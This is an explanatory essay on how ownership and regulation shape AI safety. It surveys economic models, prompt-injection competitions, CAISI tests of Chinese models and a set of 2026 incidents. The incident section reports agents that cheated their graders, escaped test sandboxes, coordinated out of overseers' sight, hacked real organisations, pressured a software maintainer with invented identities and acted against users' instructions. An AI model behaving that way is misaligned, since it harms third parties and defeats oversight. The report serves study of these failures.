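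One of their examples is ESMOR, a company that ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey. Its contract specified what types of workers it should employ, but the company was still able to hire former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

In the model, a manager puts effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but damages quality by b(e). Improvements add β(i), after subtracting what they cost to carry out. The contract covers none of this. The best result for society satisfies

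c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1,

where the prime marks the gain or damage from one more unit of effort, and each unit of effort costs 1.

A private manager who owns the prison can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps the savings while the government bears the damage. To earn anything from an improvement, however, the manager has to negotiate a higher price, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The private owner therefore chooses

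c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

A public manager needs the government's permission for either kind of change, so damage to quality counts. But the government can also replace the manager and still use part of the manager's ideas. If λ is the fraction of the gain it would lose by doing so, the public manager chooses

(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1.

The private owner's condition omits the damage term b′, so private owners cut costs too much. The factor λ/2 in the public manager's conditions shrinks every reward, so public managers do too little of everything.

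Suppose c(e) = 16√e, b(e) = 12√e, β(i) = 16√i and λ = ½, with amounts in millions of dollars. Each dollar saved then causes 75 cents of damage.

| | Best for society | Private owner | Public owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs saved | 32 | 128 | 8 |
| Quality lost through cost cutting | 24 | 96 | 6 |
| Quality gained through improvements | 128 | 64 | 32 |
| Cost of the manager's effort | 68 | 80 | 4.25 |
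| Net gain | 68 | 16 | 29.75 |

For an AI developer, cost cutting might mean skipping a test that no rule requires, and an improvement might be a better defence against prompt injection. With these numbers, the private owner produces twice as much improvement as the public owner but sixteen times as much damage, so public ownership gives the better overall result.

Now suppose that better rules close most of the gaps, so that a dollar saved does only 12.5 cents of damage. The private owner's net gain rises to $96 million and the public owner's to about $49 million. The private owner now does better, although neither owner's motives have changed. Hart and colleagues therefore prefer private companies for making weapons, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and invention matters a lot. They prefer public ownership for high-security prisons, because nobody can write down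 in advance when a guard may use force. They also note that a regulation is a kind of incomplete contract. The same reasoning applies to a private AI developer under a safety law, so the case for public ownership is strongest for the risks that regulators find hardest to describe.

Hart and colleagues treat ownership and competition as separate factors. When customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, they expect competition to discipline private owners, because a firm that cuts quality has to accept a lower price. They are less confident about hospitals, since patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. People choosing a browser agent have a similar problem, and someone whose data leaks through another person's agent is not a customer, so they have no business to take elsewhere.

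Non-profits do not appear in this model either. A ban on paying out profits should weaken the motive to cut costs, but managers could still spend the savings on salaries or faster growth. A non-profit would still need someone willing to pay for improvements.

To explain why public managers have weak incentives, Hart and colleagues simply assume that the government can replace them more easily than private managers. A later paper, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, instead attributes the weak incentives to public managers' lack of control and to soft budget constraints, meaning that they can expect more money if they overspend. If so, a public AI laboratory with a firm budget might be more inventive than the table suggests, but it would also have more reason to cut corners.

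### A race in which nobody earns a profit

Many people who worry about commercial AI worry most about the race to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models that race without including who owns the competitors.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

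A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε gains ε/μ in its chance of winning, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

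s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With μ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest. The model then predicts that two teams who are bitter enemies (e = 1) will cause a disaster half the time, and five such teams 80% of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five still cause a disaster 60% of the time.

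Knowing more about teams' capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. With μ = 2 and two bitter enemies, the risk is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has good reason to cut precautions. The effect of adding teams also depends on what they know. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

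Armstrong and colleagues describe a successful project as "profitable", but their formulas do not include revenue, shareholders or the price of a safeguard. In their model, two states would race in the same way as two firms with the same enmity and information. The race formulas cover two or more teams, but the payoffs imply that a single developer of any kind would not race, because lowering its safety could not improve its position and would only make a disaster more likely.

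Ownership can still influence the race through the number of teams and the enmity between them. If a government merged five domestic laboratories that had one foreign rival, six teams would become two. With e = 1, μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk would fall from 83% to 50%. A private merger would have the same effect. But some of this reduction in risk could be lost if the government treated the foreign laboratory's success as a national defeat, whereas the private firms had seen it as lost sales. *AI race*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a race between governments rather than firms could also make war between great powers more likely.

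A charitable mission does not necessarily reduce enmity either. A non-profit that thinks its rivals are reckless may dread their winning more than a company would. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the non-profit would then take more risks to stop them.

The model probably overstates how safe a lone developer would be. In the model, precautions slow a team down but cost no money, so a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on them. Shavell's $10 billion firm also had no rivals, yet it refused to buy the safeguard. The model also assumes that any team can be completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny for superintelligence.

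### A safety rule that lowers safety

Often one company makes a general AI model and another adapts it, for example into a tool for hospitals. Each can leave safety work to the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets minimum safety standards for one or both companies.

In the simplest version, the maker brings the model to safety level β₀, and the adapter then raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × β₁. The maker receives a share δ of the revenue and the adapter gets the rest. Their profits are

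maker: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

adapter: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²,

where c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each. Because the costs are squared, each further step costs more than the one before.

Laufer and colleagues set r, c₀ and c₁ to 1. If the firms split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the maker invests enough to bring the product to 0.25, and the adapter adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each firm earns 0.1875.

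Now the regulator requires the adapter to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the firms had already reached. The maker stops investing in safety, because the adapter must now reach 0.49 alone and can still make a small profit doing so. The maker's profit rises to 0.245, the adapter's falls to about 0.005, and safety falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both firms a share of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind lowers safety. When they let the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit, the maker takes about 88% of the revenue and the adapter makes no profit.

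A stronger rule that covers both firms has the opposite effect. If the maker must reach 0.5 and the adapter 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms could not rely on a promise to do this without the rule, because once the maker had reached 0.5, the adapter would earn more by stopping at 0.75. Marx's London box-maker wanted a legal limit on working hours for a similar reason. Because regulation can raise profits, a company's support for it does not necessarily show that the company puts safety before profit.

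The model includes profit, but the problem comes from dividing the work between two owners rather than from private ownership itself. Two public agencies with separate budgets could have the same problem. With the same numbers, a single owner, public or private, that controlled both stages and counted their combined revenue and costs would choose 0.5 for the general model and 1 for the finished product. The strong rule requires these same values, but the single owner would choose them without regulation.

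A non-profit maker that values safety for its own sake would do better without regulation, but a weak rule could still lead it to invest less in safety. Suppose it gains an extra 0.5 from each unit of safety in the finished product. Without regulation, it invests up to 0.5 and the product reaches 0.75. It would not cut back under a floor of 0.49 on the adapter, but it would under a floor of 0.74, because it could then reduce its own investment to about 0.13 and still get a product almost as safe.

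In the worked example, the weak rule lowers safety by only 0.01, which is not alarming by itself. The direction of the change is more useful than its size, and it depends on the assumption that customers pay for safety. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, firms will invest little in safety to begin with, so a weak rule will displace less voluntary effort.

### When the state owns the company it regulates

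In Laufer and colleagues' model, the regulator has no financial stake in any company. Suppose the state owns the maker, wants its profit, and also sets the rules. It could leave its own company unregulated and require the adapter to reach a safety level of 1. With revenue still split equally, the maker would invest only about 0.29 and earn 0.41, rather than the 0.25 it would earn if the rule covered both companies. The adapter would have to do the rest and earn nothing. The product would be just as safe, but the private adapter would pay for most of the safety and total profit would be smaller.

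State ownership can reduce safety when most of the victims live abroad. Suppose that a wholly foreign-owned company makes the product that needs Shavell's $300 million safeguard, and that 80% of the harm would fall abroad. A national regulator will insist on the safeguard, because it saves the country's citizens $200 million in expected harm and costs them nothing. If the state then buys the company, its taxpayers must pay the $300 million, which is more than the safeguard saves them, so even an honest regulator loses its reason to insist. This gives a precise form to Kalash's worry that a state with shares in an AI company may hesitate to regulate it.

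There is also a serious argument for combining the two roles. Hart and colleagues imagine a country that sells its nuclear weapons to a company and writes a contract for their use. The company could withhold the weapons in an emergency or threaten the country with them, and the government might have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting, which could be too late. By contrast, the government can immediately dismiss a general who has access to the weapons and behaves suspiciously. The company in this example resembles Acemoglu's Corporation X, but not the maker of an ordinary chatbot.

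Separating the regulator from the owner does not guarantee enforcement. At the New Jersey detention centre, ESMOR broke its promises about training guards, and the immigration service did not do what it could to enforce the contract. Hart and colleagues blame this partly on the agency's weak incentives when facing a contractor determined to cut costs. If the agency had owned the centre, its incentives would still have been weak, but nobody would have been cutting costs for private profit.

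Officials may also choose the wrong form of ownership for their own reasons. In Hart and colleagues' model, a corrupt politician prefers to privatise because a private owner can expect future profits and will pay a bribe to get them. A public manager has no secure income to bribe with, because the next official can replace them. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs keeps too much in public hands. A government could be tempted to sell an AI laboratory cheaply to a friend or to fill a public one with allies.

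### What the models leave out

The model of weak regulation mostly leaves out politics, since its regulator announces a standard once and never revises it. In practice, a weak law might make a stronger one easier to pass, or it might persuade legislators that the problem is solved. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an online essay, considers both possibilities and finds no clear evidence for either. A rule that slightly lowered safety this year could still be worthwhile if it led to a strong one later.

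The models also mostly treat an organisation as one person who bears the consequences of each decision. That does not fit Altman, who runs OpenAI without a stake in it. Hart and colleagues briefly consider companies whose managers do not own them, and expect the excessive cost cutting to continue because owners and managers can share the savings. Determining whether a manager who wants fame or influence behaves the same way requires evidence about how such people act.

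Perhaps the most important thing these models leave out is that developers can disagree about the size of the risk. Shavell's firm knows that the safeguard cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. Suppose a $2 trillion company believes that it cuts the chance from 0.02% to 0.01%. By the company's own estimate, the safeguard saves only $10 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard for $300 million, even though it could pay for all the harm. A poorer developer that believed the true figures and cared about the victims would buy it. Statistics from other industries can test what the models predict about wealth and ownership, but the most advanced AI doesn't yet have a long accident record from which to estimate the chance of disaster.

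## Tests of AI models from different developers

Instead of relying on accident records, researchers can run the same attacks on models from many developers and count how often each model fails. A weakness that every model shares most likely comes from the technology. If some developers' models fail ten times as often as others', decisions inside those companies probably explain part of the gap, though the owners may not have made them.

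### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make AI agents break their own rules. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from eight companies. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical service where the agent had to keep each patient's records private.

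More than 62,000 attempts in the competition succeeded, and attackers repeatedly got every model to do every forbidden thing on the organisers' list. Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time when the instructions were planted in material the agent read, compared with 5.7% when attackers addressed the agent directly. The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. Most of the models committed nearly all of the forbidden acts within ten attempts at each.

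*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with a harder task for attackers, who had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The hijacked agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline without knowing that anything went wrong.

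This time 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine companies, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attackers again succeeded against every model, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the earlier example, where agents met hostile text 1,000 times, those rates would mean 5 successful attacks on Claude and 85 on Gemini. Real rates should be lower, because the competitors could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and most criminals can't.

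The organisers hid the models' names from contestants, so a model's reputation did not draw more attacks. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as British and American government researchers. Anthropic's models came first, so its staff's involvement is a possible conflict of interest.

After the competition, the researchers tried successful attacks on other models, which produced the most useful result for the engineering thesis. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 worked on Opus. One group of nearly identical messages succeeded against nine models in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in something the large models share, such as how they learn to follow instructions. If they are right, some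 developers have trained their models to resist the easier attacks, but the harder attacks exploit a flaw that no developer has removed.

The developers are rivals, but they cooperate on this problem. Gray Swan gives each laboratory the attacks that worked on its own models, and it has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, which makes the Beam model, is also funding a similar large-prize contest jointly with other developers. This cooperation doesn't show that the companies would also agree to slow down, because sharing attacks does a developer little harm, whereas delaying a product could lose it customers.

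### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Databases once had a similar problem. A visitor could type a command into a box meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text through separate channels, so the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model receives all its input as one stream of text. Developers put markers around each part of the stream to show where it came from, and train the model to give more weight to the user than to a web page. But the model learns this weighting from examples, and an unusual message can still override it.

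Better labels would not be enough either, because users often want an agent to act on what it reads. Someone might ask an agent to answer their landlord's email and send whatever documents he requests in it. If a thief writes a convincing email in the landlord's name, the agent has to judge whether the user would want it to carry out the request, and people get this wrong too.

Experts disagree about whether AI models will always be vulnerable to prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that preventing it is "impossible in the general case", though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the paper behind this claim was about a different attack, in which users themselves trick a model. The reader accepted that models which take in all their input as one undifferentiated stream may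 always be open to some confusion, but thought other designs were possible. If the reader is right, the hazard comes from today's technology rather than from AI in general, and spending on new designs might remove it.

Testing can't prove that an agent is safe. Willison (2026) thinks training has made injection attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where one could do irreversible damage, and notes that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker will fail. If an attack fails 6,000 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 6,000, or 0.05%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent service that received 100,000 hostile messages could suffer about 50 successful attacks, and possibly more if future attackers are better than the testers.

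A developer can greatly limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions. For example, the component that reads web pages might be unable to send email. These restrictions make the agent less useful, since it could no longer read the landlord's message and act on it.

Training a model to resist attacks may also make it less useful. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 41.9% for a small Gemini model and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of legitimate tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

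### What explains the differences

Schneier quotes results that Anthropic published in July 2026 for its new model, Opus 5, and several other models. In the test, an attacker gets 15 attempts at each task.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
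| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, but the observed rate was 20%. Some tasks are evidently much easier to attack than others, so a model with a low average can still have almost no defence on a few tasks.

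Legal form does not explain these results. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both unlisted public benefit corporations, yet attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against OpenAI's best model as against Anthropic's. The result for Meta, a listed company that its founder controls, fell between theirs. Results also differed widely among OpenAI's three models, although they have the same owner.

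Anthropic has an interest in a table that its own models top, but other tests give similar results. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes attacks on agents doing legal work, such as attempts to make them send a client's confidential email to the wrong person. Attackers hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 66.2% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.5%. When the testers ran the same two models in a different agent program, the figures were 65.0% and 12.5%, so most of the difference came from the models rather than the software around them.

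Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the 2026 competition even though Google's parent, Alphabet, is one of the richest companies in the world, so money is not enough to explain how well a model resists attack. Capability doesn't explain much either. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between attackers' success rate against a model and its score on a hard science exam (a correlation of −0.31), which could easily have arisen by chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within a single company, more capable models do tend to be more robust. Attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus, the most capable of the three.

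A model can also do well because it can't keep track of enough text. In the legal tests, attackers hijacked the open model OSS-120B only 30.9% of the time, less than half as often as GPT-5.2, even though OSS-120B had weaker safety training. It missed the planted instructions because it lost track of the text.

The remaining explanation is each developer's training methods and priorities. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. The best evidence that a developer can change its results is the improvement between two Google models, both owned by Alphabet. When the researchers replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

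The results count against the idea that one can predict a model's security from whether its developer is publicly listed, founder-controlled or under a non-profit. They don't rule out ownership as a cause, because owners may shape a company's priorities. Anthropic, for example, may work harder on prompt injection because of its founders' beliefs, or because its customers want agents they can trust with their files. Each model family belongs to one company, so "family and training" covers everything that differs between companies, including their owners.

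Neither competition tested the effect of public ownership, because all the models came from companies, including Amazon, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Researchers could run the same tests on a public model such as Apertus, but the comparison would be fair only if it were about as capable as the commercial models. A less capable model might seem secure for the same reason OSS-120B did.

### American tests of Chinese models

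The widest gaps between developers appear in tests by the US government. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Agents based on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. The DeepSeek model then answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

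CAISI is not neutral on this question. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the report a political hit piece that used fear to protect American companies from free competition, and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. That objection doesn't affect the hijacking result, because a model can be easy to hijack even if nobody sabotaged it.

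The choice of US models for comparison is a more serious problem. CAISI used three from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and none from Google. In the later competition, which tested models from these three companies and DeepSeek, OpenAI's and Anthropic's were among the most robust. Competitors found at least one working attack on DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario they tried, but they did the same with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attacks on it succeeded more often than on any other model. So part of the apparent gap between the United States and China may be a gap between two careful companies and everyone else.

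A Chinese developer's model later did much better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. The model's developer, Z.ai, is a Beijing company that had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks on a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted it for longer than other open models did, but not for as long as the closed US models. CAISI would have had little reason to publish these results if it only wanted to make Chinese AI look bad.

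Z.ai had outside shareholders, while DeepSeek's founder still owned nearly all of his company when CAISI tested its models in 2025. Z.ai's better result is weak evidence in favor of stock-market ownership, because the models are most of a year apart and Z.ai had been listed for only five months when it released GLM-5.2.

CAISI's tests of Chinese models also leave out some of what a customer might encounter. When it evaluated GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own computers, but it tested the US models' security through their companies' services, with the extra filters switched on. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is still reasonable, because anyone can download the Chinese models and run them without a filter.

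One difference in the 2025 report probably does depend on who has power over the developer. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. Language models have no technical tendency to favour a particular party, so the likely cause is the political system that Chinese developers work in. The state did not need shares in DeepSeek to have this influence.

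A joint report on Chinese models from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares them to the Huawei telephone equipment that Congress later paid to remove from American networks. It warns that the models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This broader claim applies the ownership thesis to governments rather than shareholders, holding that the same code is more dangerous when a rival state has authority over its maker. The tests described here cannot confirm or refute it, because it concerns behaviour they would not detect.

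### Coding skill and hacking skill

The ability to find flaws in a program is dual-use, since whoever finds one can repair it or use it to break in. A programmer fixing a bug traces what the program does with unexpected input, finds where it goes wrong, and writes code to test that diagnosis. An attacker does much the same work, then writes code to exploit the flaw.

We can see how closely programming and security skills go together from CAISI's figures for five models, including Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong security skills. PortBench tests ordinary programming by having a model rewrite a program in another language. ExploitBench gives a model one of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards taking control. The third test uses difficult security puzzles.

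| Model | Rewriting programs | Exploiting browser flaws | Security puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1% | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.8% | No result | 32% (partly estimated) |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Of the five models, the two that scored highest on programming also scored highest on both security tests. General intelligence alone does not seem to explain this. GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions and on one set of competition mathematics problems, but only about half as high on rewriting programs and less than half as high on exploiting flaws. However, those science and mathematics tests are too easy to separate the top models, and five models are too few to prove that training for programming produces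 skill at hacking.

Results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggest that the link is looser than the table implies. Kimi K3 reached first place on a widely followed coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never gained full control of the browser component in 41 attempts, while the strongest models managed it in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

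The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If Moonshot took Claude's answers on general knowledge and programming but few on hacking, Kimi could have learned to program well without learning to hack. The accusation comes from a government competing with China, so it needs independent evidence. If the explanation is right, a developer has some control over which dangerous skills come with programming ability, at least when it distills another model.

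The link between programming and hacking also doesn't explain why developers train for programming so heavily. A critic can say that they do it because programming models sell. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests but published no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. There is a market for such models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its own model on a Chinese one because this was much cheaper than what OpenAI and Anthropic offered.

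Developers may also want a model that can program for reasons other than profit. A public research institute would want one for its scientists, and an intelligence agency might deliberately train one to hack. A different owner might avoid much of the hazard by building a narrower model, such as one for translation or medicine, but an owner that wanted a model to program well would probably get some of the hacking ability too.

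Developers have more choice about who can use the skill once it exists. Anthropic and OpenAI put filters on the public versions of their models in the table, so CAISI had to test unfiltered versions to measure the models' full ability. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten exploit-writing tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Both are open-weight models, meaning the developer publishes the billions of numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run it and remove any safeguards it has.

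### How far open-weight models lag behind

If a company keeps a dangerous model private or adds filters to it, the protection lasts only until someone releases a similar model without filters. Estimates of that delay vary with who makes them. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about level with US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, using a set of tests it had chosen before seeing the results. NDTV reports that UK AISI estimates the best Chinese open-weight models, including V4 Pro, trail the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

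Sources also disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. CAISI's figures show it widening, while an independent index cited by The Decoder shows it staying roughly constant. In hacking, the lag is already short by some measures. CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February.

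A delay of four to eight months helps if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the leading models find. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that Kimi could break into a well-protected company. But nobody can withdraw a model after people have downloaded it, and UK AISI warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

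What a cautious owner could achieve depends on how the followers keep up. If they develop their skills independently, a leading company that holds back a dangerous model gives everyone else only those few extra months. If they depend on copying, as the House committees claim of much of China's progress, the leader's decision not to build or release the model would slow them too. The leading companies' owners would then have considerable influence over when this hazard spreads, even to models they don't own.

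## Incidents at AI companies in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In these tests, a developer gives an agent a hacking puzzle and switches off its usual filters to learn how much harm someone could do by misusing the model. The agents were supposed to attack only made-up targets. How they reached real ones and how long it took anyone to notice are evidence about developers' decisions that testing a finished model can't provide.

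### What the agents did

The most serious case happened at OpenAI. On 8 July, agents working on a set of puzzles called ExploitGym got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and downloaded four private collections of its code, according to OpenAI's technical report. No person told them to. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had set up a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an unsolvable puzzle. They were trying to fool the program that marked their answers and were looking for clues about it on Hugging Face.

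OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. In four of the runs, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. In a different test, a newer model stopped once it realised its target was real.

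In a similar case, one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems and changed them. Meta, too, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google, part of a listed company, has acknowledged a case of its own and also traced it to a misconfigured test, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

The same thing happened at a public body, UK AISI. Its *Incident Report* says that AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several companies' models, and that in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

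In October, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrators' credentials and private test records. Trajectory Labs had deliberately given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch could not confirm this, according to *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, andreyex.ru's Russian summary of an American news report.

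| Who ran the agents | Legal form at the time | When | How it came to light | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unlisted public benefit corporation under a non-profit | 8–19 July | Hugging Face caught the intrusion; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Unlisted public benefit corporation | From April | Its own review of past tests, 23–24 July | 30 July |
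| Meta | Listed, founder-controlled | By early August | The Information reported it and Meta confirmed it | August |
| UK AISI | Government body | 25–28 July | Its own security alert, 28 July | 4 August |
| Trajectory Labs | Research company | 20 October | Epoch AI noticed suspicious activity | By 16 November |

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all published within about a week of learning what had happened, but the longer delays came before they knew. Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and neither of the two victims it managed to contact had noticed them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California alleged in a November complaint that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their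 own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent's hack of a national healthcare database in Australia emerged only in September. If both refer to the same episode, the public learned of it about three months after it happened.

Companies had removed the usual safeguards for most of these tests, but that doesn't explain two November reports about products in use, which appear in Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Meta's Muse agent read an employee's private Signal messages, which the employee said they had never allowed. Meta called its cases isolated. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on its own staff's accounts. None of the attempts worked, but one user had told the bot four times not to act on its own.

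### Technical faults, bad tests and choices

Part of the cause is technical. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and an agent can earn the reward by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that cheating became more common during a training run behind the model that led the attack, and that training then reinforced it. OpenAI also found that its agents adopted goals from one another too readily. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Nobody yet knows how to reliably train agents out of either habit.

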